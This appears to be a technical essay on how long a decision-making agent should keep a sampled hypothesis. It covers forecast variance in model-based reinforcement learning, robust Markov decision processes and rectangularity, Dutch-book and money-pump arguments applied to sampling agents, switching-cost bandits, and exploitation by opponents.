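A posterior compares hypotheses only with one another. In the self-confirming example, the agent may become practically certain of A even though A predicts an average reward of 1.0 for action 1 and the true average is 0.6. The agent can easily detect the error by comparing the data directly with A's prediction. After 100 steps on action 1, the average reward has a standard error of 0.1, so a shortfall of 0.4 is four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. If the agent has settled on B instead, action 2 has an average reward of 0.2 where B predicts 1.0, and 25 steps are enough for an equally clear result.

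An agent that fails such a test has reason to add hypotheses, or to call in someone who can, because every hypothesis on its list may be wrong. The pricing firm, for example, could add hypotheses with a steeper or a flatter slope. Redrawing from the same list is not enough if all of its hypotheses are wrong, and in the self-confirming regime the posterior would return the same hypothesis anyway.

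Like redrawing on surprise, the test misses a wrong hypothesis if the agent's own actions never produce evidence against it. The courier who assumes "bad bridge" takes the tunnel every morning and sees nothing to contradict that assumption. An agent that gives up a hypothesis only on evidence against it therefore needs a second rule, such as redrawing at set intervals while the posterior leaves real doubt.

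## Choosing how to draw hypotheses inside the agent's own forecasts

An agent that plans by simulation needs hypotheses for its forecasts as well as for its actions. It simulates each plan many times, using a hypothesis to predict what happens each time, and compares plans by the results. The agent can draw a new hypothesis before every real action and still keep a single one throughout each forecast, because the two choices are separate. How long it should keep a hypothesis within a forecast depends mainly on whether the unknown quantity actually changes during the forecast period.

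### An unknown drift

A boat sails for 100 steps on a fixed heading. A current pushes it sideways by the same distance at every step, but the agent doesn't know the distance. Its probabilities for this drift follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 units per step.

If the agent draws one drift for each simulated future, the boat ends up off course by 100 times that drift, so the standard deviation of its final position is 100 × 0.1 = 10 units. If the agent draws a new drift at every simulated step, the final position is the sum of 100 independent drifts. Their variances add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the standard deviation is 1 unit. In general, holding each draw for h steps of an n-step forecast gives a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(h × n).

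| Each simulated drift lasts | Standard deviation of final position | Forecast chance of ending more than 5 units off course |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 10 | 62% |
| 10 steps | 3.2 | 11% |
| 1 step | 1 | Under one in a million |

The first row is correct. On a real voyage, the current pushes the boat the same way 100 times. In a forecast that redraws at every step, each push is equally likely to go left or right, so the pushes mostly cancel. Simulating more futures doesn't help, because it only gives the agent a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Redrawing understates the spread by a factor of √n, where n is the number of steps, so the error grows with the length of the forecast. The factor is about 3 for 10 steps and 100 for 10,000.

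Suppose rocks lie more than 5 units to either side of the course at the end of the voyage. Hitting them loses 100 points and a detour loses 10. Under the correct forecast, the expected loss from sailing straight on is 62 points, so the agent takes the detour. Under the forecast that redraws the hypothesis at every step, the expected loss is less than 0.0001 points, so the agent sails on and has a 62% chance of hitting the rocks.

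#### When redrawing is right

If gusts of wind also push the boat sideways by an independent amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the agent should draw a new gust at every simulated step while keeping the current fixed. The final standard deviation is then √(100 + 9), or 10.4. Redrawing both at every step gives 3.2, which is far too low, and holding both fixed gives 31.6, which is far too high. Machine-learning researchers call the agent's uncertainty about the current *epistemic*, because the current is a fixed fact that the agent has too little data to know. They call randomness in the world itself, such as the gusts, *aleatoric*.

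An agent can also redraw the current at every simulated step without error if it first updates on what has happened in the simulation. Suppose there are no gusts and the first simulated step moves the boat 0.15 units to the right. The drift must then be 0.15, so every later draw returns 0.15. Repeated draws could reproduce a single draw of a policy for the same reason. Keeping one draw for the whole simulation gives the same forecasts without updating at every simulated step.

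Redrawing without updating also hides the value of learning. A sensible plan for the boat is to watch its movement for five steps and then correct the heading. This plan scores well if each simulated future has one current, because the boat can use the first five steps to predict what the current will do later. If the current changes at random at every step, those observations don't help with prediction and the plan looks useless. Each imagined episode in Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP therefore keeps one hypothesis from start to finish.

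### A test on simulated robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) compared the two ways of drawing hypotheses in a system called PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). PETS uses an ensemble of five neural networks to predict how a robot will move. Each network is trained on a different random resample of the robot's experience and serves as one hypothesis, like the heads of bootstrapped DQN. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state, to allow for randomness in the movement itself.

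PETS chooses each action as follows:

1. It proposes many possible sequences of actions.
2. For each sequence, it simulates 20 futures from the robot's present state.
3. It averages the predicted reward over the 20 futures and uses the best sequences to propose better ones.
4. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

In the version called TS1, each simulated future picks one of the five networks at random at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same network throughout. Chua and colleagues note that TS∞ fits their assumption that the laws of motion don't change. TS∞ also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Futures that share a network differ because of randomness in the movement, while differences between the networks' average futures reflect a lack of data.

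PETS averages over all the futures it forecasts before it chooses an action, so it never acts on a single draw. The comparison therefore concerns only the draws inside those forecasts.

The researchers tested PETS on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a moving cart, reaching with a seven-jointed robot arm, pushing with the same arm, and making a two-legged half-cheetah run. PETS matched the eventual performance of PPO, which learns without a model of the world, in fewer than 100 trials on every task. On the half-cheetah, it needed about 125 times less data than PPO. But the method of drawing networks within forecasts made only a minor difference, and the type of network mattered more. Ensembles of networks that predicted distributions did best on every task except the cart, and a single network that predicted one definite outcome did worst.

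This doesn't contradict the boat example. PETS replans from the robot's true position after every action, so it can correct for a bad forecast almost at once, as a sailor could by adjusting the heading at every step. It also ranks plans by their average reward, and two forecasts with very different spreads can have similar averages. The scores measured reward, not whether the forecasts gave rare accidents the right probabilities. The result suggests that either method will do for a robot that can keep correcting itself, but it is weak evidence about plans the agent can't revise, such as sailing past the rocks on a fixed heading.

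Chua and colleagues also varied how far ahead the planner looked on the half-cheetah task. With single-outcome forecasts, planning too far ahead worked badly because errors compounded. Planning with many simulated futures was much less sensitive to this. The futures spread apart over time, so distant rewards had less influence on the choice of action. TS1 limits this spreading because each future keeps switching networks, so disagreements between networks can't build up. TS1 should therefore give less protection against compounding errors in long forecasts.

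### Stopping forecasts before they go wrong

Designers of learned simulators, or *world models*, often deal with compounding errors by shortening the forecasts. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how a single network tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs and how disagreement within an ensemble can reveal this. The method MBPO, for example, uses an ensemble to decide how many steps ahead its forecasts are reliable enough to train on. Shorter forecasts also reduce the harm from redrawing. Over five steps, the boat's forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 if the agent holds the drift and 0.22 if it redraws, a factor of about 2 instead of 10.

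Recent work lets the length of a forecast vary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It ends a forecast when the model's uncertainty about the current state and action passes a threshold set from the range of uncertainties in the recorded data, with no fixed limit on length. The uncertainty varies greatly even within those data, so a fixed limit would cut off many forecasts that were still reliable. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar rule while training the world model itself. On two four-legged robots, ANYmal-D and Ant, the ensemble version predicted at least as accurately as a model trained with fixed-length forecasts and used substantially fewer simulated steps.

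A rule like this can miss a persistent error if it checks only one step at a time. In the boat example, the hypotheses' predictions of the next push differ by the same amount at step 100 as at step 1, although the accumulated error may have reached 10 units. A threshold on that difference would stop the forecast at the first step or not at all.

#### World models that become too confident

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem in the recurrent state-space model, the type of world model used by the Dreamer family of agents. This model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and forecasts how these numbers will change. The researchers trained two versions of the model on four simulated movement tasks, with five training runs per task. They also trained five separate networks to predict the next latent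 state and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions disagreed.

They then ran 50-step forecasts from familiar and unfamiliar starting points, carried out the same actions in the simulator, and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones. The forecasts became less accurate over time in both cases. The measured uncertainty stayed low throughout the forecasts from familiar points, while in those from unfamiliar points it began high but soon fell to the same low level, even as the errors grew. A rule that stopped forecasts at high uncertainty would have let many of the forecasts from unfamiliar points continue.

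In forecasts from 1,000 random starting points per training run, the model also consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received a new observation at every step.

Berger and colleagues suggest that the forecasts drift towards situations that were common in training. The networks' predictions agree there because the training data is plentiful, and in these tasks the common situations also tend to be the ones where a trained agent earns high rewards. Plots of the forecasts support this explanation, but the researchers treat the plots as qualitative evidence. An ensemble that predicted the robot's physical state directly behaved differently in one comparison. Its forecast from an unfamiliar starting point became unstable, but its uncertainty stayed high, which gave warning of the error.

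Using the same network throughout each forecast may not solve this problem. It preserves disagreements between hypotheses, but the networks will disagree little if they have all learned the same bias towards familiar situations. Berger and colleagues think the remedy may require changing the world model itself, not just how it estimates uncertainty.

### Planning for the worst hypothesis

Some proposals for safe AI recommend that an agent choose the plan that does best under the worst hypothesis on its list, instead of averaging over hypotheses. Letting the hypothesis change during a forecast tends to make such an agent too cautious rather than too confident.

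Suppose a road has two gates and exactly one charges a toll of 10 points. The agent doesn't know which, and will find out only when it gets a bill after the journey. Under hypothesis A the first gate charges, and under hypothesis B the second does. The agent can instead take a longer, toll-free road, but it loses 15 points if it does.

If the agent picks the worst hypothesis once for the whole journey, it expects to lose 10 points at the gates under either hypothesis, so it takes the gates. If it picks the worst hypothesis separately at each step, it assumes A at the first gate and B at the second. It then expects to lose 20 points at the gates, which is impossible under either hypothesis, so it takes the longer road and loses 15 points instead of 10.

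In symbols, if r(t, h) is the reward at step t under hypothesis h, then

Σ [lowest r(t, h) over h] ≤ lowest over h of [Σ r(t, h)],

where both sums run over the steps. The two sides are equal if one hypothesis is the worst at every step. If the boat's drift can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, for instance, the worst case is 20 units off course whether the drift is fixed or can change. The two sides differ when different hypotheses do their damage at different times.

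The tolls also show that redrawing at random doesn't always narrow a forecast. If A and B are equally likely and the agent redraws at each gate, it predicts a total toll of 0, 10 or 20 points with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, although the true total is always 10. Redrawing makes the errors at different steps independent, which narrows the forecast for the boat, where they would otherwise add up, but widens it for the tolls, where they would otherwise cancel.

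#### Static and time-varying uncertainty

The best plan for a Markov decision process can be very sensitive to its transition probabilities, which people usually have to estimate from limited data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar (2005) developed worst-case planning for processes where these probabilities are uncertain.

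The researchers describe the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent, who picks the probabilities that are worst for the agent. Nilim and El Ghaoui's earlier short paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, distinguishes *stationary* uncertainty, where the opponent picks only once, from *time-varying* uncertainty, where the opponent can pick again at every step within the same limits. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits Iyengar with introducing the same distinction under the names *static* and *dynamic*.

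The static version usually fits the data better, because repeated observations of one fixed process show which probabilities are plausible. But it is hard to solve. Grand-Clément (2026) reports in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lecture notes with the same title as the survey, that finding the policy with the best worst case is NP-hard even with two hypotheses, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore estimate the limits as if the probabilities were fixed, but plan as if they could vary. Letting the probabilities vary cannot improve the worst case, so the plan's true worst case is at least as good as the one they calculate, and may be much better, as at the toll gates.

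One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how large the difference can be. A system has two states and earns 1 point whenever it stays where it is. Under one hypothesis every step leads to the first state, and under the other every step leads to the second. Starting in the first state with a discount factor of 0.9, the system earns a total of 10 under the first hypothesis and 9 under the second. An opponent who alternates between the hypotheses makes it change state at every step, so it earns nothing. Grand-Clément also lets the opponent use a fixed mixture of the two hypotheses, which lowers the worst total for a fixed choice to about 5, still more than the system earns when the opponent alternates.

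A time-varying opponent also makes learning worthless. In another of his examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which earns 1 point and the other nothing. If the opponent must decide at the start which action is the good one, the agent can choose by coin toss on the first trial and learn the answer from the result. Over 100 trials without discounting, it expects 99.5 points. If the opponent can decide again before each trial, the first result doesn't help the agent predict the second, so its best plan is to toss a coin every time, for an expected 50 points.

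### Rectangularity

Worst-case planning is much easier when the set of hypotheses is *rectangular*, meaning that the opponent's choice in one situation never limits its choices in another. Such a set includes every combination of the probabilities it allows for each state and action.

The two toll hypotheses don't form a rectangular set, which would also have to include "both gates charge" and "neither gate charges". Grand-Clément proves that if the opponent can choose again at every step, after seeing the state and the agent's action, the agent's best worst-case result is the same as it would be with the smallest rectangular set that contains its hypotheses. Choosing the worst hypothesis again at every step therefore has the same effect as adding combinations that the agent had already ruled out.

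With a rectangular set, the agent can plan backwards from the end. If V(s) is the best worst-case total from state s onwards, then

V(s) = highest over actions of [lowest over allowed probabilities of the expected value of (reward + V(next state))].

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the report that preceded Iyengar's article, proves this formula for rectangular sets. It also shows that planning with the formula takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning for suitable sets estimated from data.

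#### Plans that the agent will still want to follow

The formula requires the best choice at each point to depend only on what lies ahead, and a set that isn't rectangular can break this condition. Suppose the agent at the toll road can also drive around the second gate at a loss of 6 points. With only hypotheses A and B, its best plan at the start is to go through both gates and lose 10. Going around the second gate could lose 16, because the first gate might be the one that charges.

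The agent passes the first gate and learns nothing, because any loss comes later. If it now considers only future losses, it could lose 10 points at the second gate but would lose 6 by going around, so it changes its plan and goes around. If A is true, it loses 16 points in total, which is what it wanted to avoid at the start.

With the rectangular set of four hypotheses, the agent works backwards. At the second gate, it would go around and lose 6 points. It could therefore lose 10 + 6 = 16 points on the gated road, so it takes the longer road and loses 15. It never has a reason to change that plan. Iyengar takes the idea of rectangularity from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Their 2003 paper *Recursive Multiple-Priors* considers agents with several priors and derives rectangular sets from the requirement that an agent's later preferences agree with its earlier plans.

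The agent could also stay consistent with its original two hypotheses by counting the toll it may already owe. At the second gate, it would compare total losses of 10 and 16 and go through as planned. But it would then have to include its past in every later calculation, and it could no longer use the simple backward formula.

For sets that are rectangular across both states and actions, the static and time-varying versions have the same best worst-case value in the long run. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that with discounting, the gap between these values shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. Iyengar objected that they had overlooked the role of rectangularity, and Grand-Clément's alternating example supports him because its set isn't rectangular and the gap persists over an infinite horizon even with discounting.

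Iyengar also warns that a rectangular set isn't always appropriate, especially over an infinite horizon. Some versions of rectangularity are less demanding. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) explains that one version requires independence only between states, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state can remain linked. Another builds all the probabilities from a few underlying factors and requires only the factors to be independent.

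As with the current and the gusts, the choice of set should depend on how the unknown quantity behaves. If the road's operator fixed the tolls long ago, the agent should plan for a loss of 10 points. If the operator can move the toll to the second gate after the agent has paid at the first, a loss of 20 points is possible and the longer road is the better choice.

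## Checking whether the agent's choices contradict each other over time

The agent at the toll road changed its plan halfway, although it had learned nothing since setting out. Philosophers and economists test for this kind of inconsistency by asking whether someone could make money from it.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts but that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example in which an agent assigns probability 0.51 to both a statement and its negation. The agent will therefore pay 0.51 for a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true, and another 0.51 for a ticket that pays 1 if it is false. Together the tickets cost 1.02 and always pay 1, so the agent loses 0.02.

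A *money pump* is a series of trades that returns an agent to where it started, but poorer. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. Starting with the full professorship, he pays the dean $20 to trade it for the assistant post, another $20 to trade that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back.

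An agent that samples hypotheses has consistent beliefs, since its posterior probabilities add up to 1 and change only when it gets evidence. But it acts as if one hypothesis were certain, which can lead to the same kinds of loss as inconsistent beliefs can.

### Buying tickets on both outcomes

Suppose an agent gives outcomes A and B a probability of 0.5 each and gets no evidence for 100 rounds. In each round, it can pay 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if A occurs, or for one that pays 1 if B occurs. After the last round, it learns which outcome occurred.

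An agent that uses its actual probabilities values each ticket at 0.5, so it buys neither. An agent that has drawn A is certain the A ticket will pay, so it buys one and expects a profit of 0.1.

The every-step agent buys about 50 tickets of each kind. The tickets cost 90 in total and about 50 of them pay 1 each, so it loses about 40 whichever outcome occurs. The draw-once agent buys 100 tickets, all of one kind. It wins 10 if its draw was right and loses 90 if it was wrong, for an average loss of 40.

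One A ticket and one B ticket together cost 1.8 and pay 1, so each pair is a small Dutch book. An agent that ends up with at least 11 tickets of each kind loses money whichever outcome occurs.

| Holding period | Average loss | Chance that the tickets lose under both outcomes | Chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 40 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 rounds | 40 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 rounds | 40 | 98% | 0.1% |
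| 1 round | 40 | practically 100% | practically nil |

Holding the draw removes the near-certain loss but leaves the expected loss unchanged. Both agents make the same mistake 100 times: they pay 0.9 for a ticket worth 0.5 by their own probabilities. Redrawing spreads the mistakes over both outcomes, which makes the total loss predictable. A loss is also nearly certain if an operator runs 100 draw-once agents, each with its own draw. About half of them win 10 and half lose 90, so together they lose about 4,000.

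Sampling at every step can also be a poor way to bet even when there is no Dutch book. If the probability of A is 0.95, the every-step agent buys about 95 A tickets and 5 B tickets. It gains 5 if A occurs and loses 85 if B occurs, so it is no longer certain to lose, and its average profit is 0.5. But an agent that buys only A tickets makes an average profit of 5.

### The cost of changing course

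An agent can lose from contradictory draws even if nobody is trading against it. A robot may have to turn round, or a factory may have to refit a production line. Two hypotheses with probabilities p and 1 − p can be drawn in either order, so successive draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p). On average, 100 redraws therefore cause 50 reversals at p = 0.5, 18 at p = 0.9 and about 2 at p = 0.99. With ten equally likely hypotheses, an average of 90 of every 100 redraws pick a different one. If each reversal loses the agent c, an agent with two hypotheses that redraws every h steps loses an average of 2p(1 − p) × c/h per step.

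Many of these reversals are avoidable. Of the 100 people who watch the courier's bridge, half hold "good bridge". When a clear morning raises the posterior of "good bridge" to 0.8, at least 30 people have to switch for the group to match it. If everyone redraws, an average of 50 switch, 40 to "good bridge" and 10 away from it. Under the rule of redrawing on surprise, with each likelihood divided by the largest, everyone who holds "good bridge" keeps it and an average of 30 of the others switch. Under this rule, nobody switches after an observation that carries no information.

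That rule doesn't match the posterior for an agent whose actions determine what it sees, and such an agent may have to change course to learn.

#### Learning when each change has a price

In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) studied this problem as a game of T rounds. An opponent decides in advance the loss, from 0 to 1, for each of k actions in each round. The agent picks an action each round and takes its loss, plus 1 more whenever it changes action. Regret compares the agent's total loss with that of the best single action in hindsight.

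If the agent sees the loss of every action, known methods keep its worst-case regret over T rounds to the order of √T, the same rate as without a penalty for switching. If it sees only the loss of the action it took, the best achievable rate is T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds, leaving out constants, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

A simple way to achieve the slower rate is to hold each action for a block of h rounds. The agent then makes T/h decisions and switches at most that many times. It can lose up to h on each decision, so the regret from learning is about h × √(T/h), or √(hT). The losses from learning and switching balance when h = T^(1/3), and each is then about T^(2/3). In a game of a million rounds, the agent would hold each action for about 100 rounds.

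Dekel and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. In their construction, one action is always better than the rest by a small gap ε, but the losses of all the actions rise and fall together along a random path, so the agent can't tell whether a lower loss means it has found the better action or the path has dipped. It can learn about the gap only by switching actions and comparing losses, and it needs about 1/ε² comparisons. If it never finds the better action, it loses about ε more per round than that action would. Over T rounds, with ε set to about T^(−1/3), the agent either makes about T^(2/3) switches or incurs about T^(2/3) in extra loss.

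If the noise were independent from round to round, the agent could stay on each action for a long time, average its losses, and find the best action with only k − 1 switches. An ordinary random walk would prevent this but would soon drift outside the range from 0 to 1. The researchers' random path combines movements on many time scales, so it stays within bounds but still forces the agent to switch often. They also proved that if a method achieves √T regret when switching carries no penalty, an opponent can force it to switch in nearly every round, again ignoring logarithms.

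In the preprint *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, Gan (2026) proves that the exact regret rate for a fixed number of actions is (T/log T)^(2/3). Holding one action throughout each block is therefore slightly worse than the best method. Gan's agent makes up to four switches at random times within a block and gives more weight to losses it observes near a switch. For a million rounds, the logarithm reduces regret by a factor of between five and six, ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

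These results describe the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the losses. An agent in a fixed world with independent noise can learn while switching actions far less often. The results still support holding an action for more than one step when switching carries a large penalty, the losses may shift over time, and the agent sees only the outcomes of its own actions.

### Whether a predictable loss shows irrationality

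Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is open to a Dutch book if its probabilities violate the rules of probability. David Lewis extended the argument to agents that change their beliefs in response to evidence in some way other than by Bayes' rule, and Paul Teller published Lewis's proof in 1973.

Suppose the courier gives "good bridge" a probability of 0.5. A clear first morning on the bridge, which also has a probability of 0.5, should raise this to 0.8, but she would raise it only to 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this offers her three bets, each of them fair by her probabilities at the time:

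1. Before the first morning, she pays 0.8 for a ticket that pays 1 if the bridge is good. The bookmaker will cancel the bet and return her money if the morning is slow.
2. She also bets on the morning itself, winning 0.1 if it is clear and losing 0.1 if it is slow.
3. If the morning is clear, she sells the ticket back for 0.6.

On a clear morning, she loses 0.2 on the ticket and wins 0.1 on the side bet. On a slow morning, she loses 0.1 on the side bet. She ends up 0.1 poorer in every case.

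An every-step agent updates its posterior by Bayes' rule, so this argument doesn't count against its beliefs. But the probabilities it acts on jump between 0 and 1 without any new evidence. If it buys an A ticket for 0.9 after drawing A and sells it for 0.1 after drawing B, it makes an extreme version of the courier's mistake.

#### The Reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1984 that the same reasoning supports a further requirement, which he called *Reflection*:

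P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r.

If an agent supposes that it will later give H a probability of r, then on that supposition it should give H a probability of r now. A sampling agent violates this rule if the certainty it acts on counts as its later probability. Before it draws, it gives A a probability of 0.5 even on the supposition that it will draw A, because a random draw provides no information about the world. After drawing A, it acts as if the probability were 1.

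The draw-once agent also faces a sure loss if someone can bet with it both before and after its draw. Before the draw, it sells a ticket on A for 0.5, with the sale cancelled if it draws B. It also accepts an even bet that wins 0.25 if it draws A and loses 0.25 if it draws B. If it draws A, it buys the ticket back for 1 and loses 0.25 overall. If it draws B, it loses 0.25 on the side bet. The agent can lose this way only once, when it moves from its posterior to its draw, and it avoids the loss if nobody can bet with it before then.

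Most philosophers think Reflection can't be a general requirement. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses an example from David Christensen in which you know you will take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly. Reflection would require you to be 99% sure now that you can fly, which is absurd. But if the argument for Reflection fails, the similar argument for Bayes' rule may fail as well.

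Christensen accepts that conclusion. He holds that an agent's beliefs at different times don't need to agree any more than two people's beliefs do. On this view, an every-step agent is like a series of people taking turns at the same job, and their disagreements aren't irrational. Briggs replies that an agent can't make inferences or plans unless its earlier and later beliefs fit together better than those of strangers. Briggs's view seems right for a designer, who has to pay for every ticket the agent buys, whichever draw led to the purchase.

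Briggs accepts the argument for Bayes' rule but rejects the one for Reflection, distinguishing incoherence from *self-doubt*, the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent. Briggs tests for incoherence by asking whether the same bets would lose in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different beliefs and would not have made them. The bets against someone who violates Bayes' rule lose in all of these worlds, but the bets against someone who violates Reflection do not. Expecting to take the drug is a case of self-doubt, which may be perfectly reasonable. By this test, 50 tickets of each kind reveal incoherence because they lose 40 in every world. The draw-once agent's 100 tickets pass because they gain 10 if its draw is right. Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that the test sets too high a standard for coherence and misclassifies some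 cases of self-doubt.

Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, finds a different flaw in the argument for Reflection. The bookmaker has to offer the last bet exactly when the agent's later probability is r. If he can misjudge that probability, he may fail to offer the bet, and the agent may then profit. Violating Bayes' rule still leads to a sure loss even if the bookmaker can misjudge that probability, because he needs to know only what evidence came in. Van Fraassen (2023) responds in *Reflection and conditionalization*.

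Rescorla's point gives the every-step agent little protection when it buys tickets. The seller offers the same two tickets in every round and doesn't need to know what the agent has drawn, because the agent picks the ticket that fits its draw. A seller who learned to predict the draws could make the agent lose more. The loss is nearly certain. The agent could draw the right outcome at least 90 times, but the chance of that is less than one in 10¹⁶.

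Maher's position in *Diachronic Rationality* is the most useful one for judging a sampling agent. He agrees that rationality does not require Reflection, but argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of belief that violates Reflection. Someone who expects to be drugged against her will has done nothing wrong, but someone who chooses to take the drug needs a good reason, and so does a designer who makes an agent act on random draws. There is a good reason on the ten-step chain, because following a draw to the end shows the agent where the reward is, but not in the ticket example, where the agent learns nothing from buying the tickets.

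### Agents that see the trades coming

Isaac Levi and Maher objected that an agent would foresee a series of bad bets and refuse the first one. Gustafsson examines the same objection as it applies to money pumps. He requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more isn't necessarily irrational.

He calls an agent *naive* if it starts on the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will later abandon it. The usual every-step agent is naive because it plans as if its current draw would govern all its future actions. A foresighted agent instead uses *backward induction*, predicting its last choice first and working back to the present. The job candidate can predict that if he had the associate post, he would pay to trade it for the full professorship. Trading the assistant post for the associate post would therefore leave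 him with his original job and less money, so he refuses and keeps the assistant post.

Gustafsson answers with the *Upfront Money Pump*, which works because the candidate looks ahead. The dean first offers to let him keep the full professorship for a small fee, with no further offers. If he refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. The candidate predicts that he would accept the assistant post at the last step. He would therefore accept the associate post at the second step, since he prefers it to the assistant post. His first choice is then between the associate post and the full professorship minus the fee. He prefers the latter, so he pays to keep a post he already had.

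The benefit of foresight to an every-step agent depends on the trades it is offered. Suppose the agent starts with one A ticket and, in each of 100 rounds, can pay 0.1 to swap between A and B. At p = 0.5, a naive agent swaps about 50 times and pays about 5, although the two tickets are worth the same by its own probabilities. A foresighted agent knows that its last draw will decide which ticket it ends up with, so it ignores every offer before the last round. In that round it swaps half the time, so it pays 0.05 on average.

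Foresight doesn't prevent the loss in the original ticket example. Each purchase looks profitable under the current draw, and refusing one ticket wouldn't stop the agent from buying another after its next draw. An agent that draws A in the first round can predict that it will buy about as many B tickets as A tickets in the other 99. It believes the B tickets are worthless, so it expects to lose 39.6 in those rounds and would pay the seller 30 to leave after the first. As in the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays to avoid its own later choices. An agent that acted on its posterior could have kept the money by buying nothing.

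### Agents that keep to a plan

A *resolute* agent avoids a money pump by adopting a plan and following it even when it would otherwise choose differently. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this reply and rejects all of them.

| Version | What happens when the agent adopts a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan even if it prefers not to | It is irrational to choose against one's overall preference |
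| Revision | It changes its preferences to fit the plan | Having to give up the original preferences suggests that they were irrational |
| Constraint | It can no longer depart from the plan | An agent with a plan can still depart from it, and binding oneself is an extra option that changes the problem |
| Second-order | A higher-level preference for steadfastness keeps it to the plan | That preference should already count among its overall preferences |
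| Fine-grained | It cares whether it has kept to the plan | A past decision is not in itself a reason to act, and a lost opportunity is a sunk cost |
| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | This doesn't stop the Upfront Money Pump, and departing from a plan one doesn't prefer isn't irrational |

Some of these objections are weaker when the agent is a program, because its designer can store the sampled model and never let the agent replace it. This removes the option to depart from a plan. Gustafsson would count this as changing the problem, but the designer is free to do so.

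The counter-preferential version also seems easier to defend for an every-step agent. In his objection, Gustafsson assumes that an agent's preference at the moment of choice reflects everything it cares about. An every-step agent's preference at that moment comes from a random draw, and its posterior may not have changed since it made the plan, so it can override the preference without going against its considered view. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences stay fixed throughout the trades. An every-step agent acts on preferences that are consistent at any one moment but change from draw to draw, so his argument against cyclic preferences doesn't directly apply to it.

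But a resolute agent does only as well as its plan. If it draws A and resolves to buy A tickets for all 100 rounds, it becomes a draw-once agent and still loses 40 on average. If it resolves to follow its posterior, it buys no tickets and loses nothing, but it no longer bets on a draw. A designer can combine the two approaches by having the agent use its posterior to value bets and trades, and keep to one draw only while it runs a test it can learn from.

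## Checking what an opponent can exploit

The ticket seller in the previous section profited without knowing which model the agent had sampled. An opponent who studies the agent can often do more damage. The safest length of time to keep a sampled model depends on whether that opponent can watch the agent's actions, supply its evidence or make it sample again.

### Opponents who watch the agent

In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same moment. Suppose they play 100 rounds, and the agent loses 1 point to the opponent if the coins match and wins 1 point from the opponent if they differ. Under hypothesis A, the opponent usually shows tails, so the agent should show heads. Under hypothesis B, the reverse is true. The agent has a posterior of 0.9 for A from earlier games against other people, and for now it doesn't update during play.

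A draw-once agent shows the same side every time. The opponent sees that side in the first round and copies it in the other 99, so the agent loses about 99. An every-step agent shows heads with probability 0.9 in each round. The opponent always shows heads, wins about 90 rounds and loses about 10, so the agent loses about 80. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each round loses nothing on average, whatever the opponent does.

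Redrawing removes so little of the loss because the odds of 0.9 to 0.1 reflect what the agent believes about the opponent, while the odds that would protect it depend on the game's payoffs. If the agent shows its likelier side with probability p and keeps each draw for h rounds, an opponent who knows p and h wins an average of 100 − 200(1 − p)/h per round.

| Rounds per draw | Average loss at odds of 0.9 to 0.1 | Average loss at even odds |
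|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8 | 99 |
| 10 | 98 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 0 |

Updating on the opponent's moves does not by itself protect an agent, because the opponent sees the same moves and can work out how the agent will react. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, give a sequence of losses that defeats any agent that always picks the option with the best record. In each round, whichever of the two options has the better record loses 1. Over 100 rounds the agent loses at least 99, while either option alone would have lost about 50.

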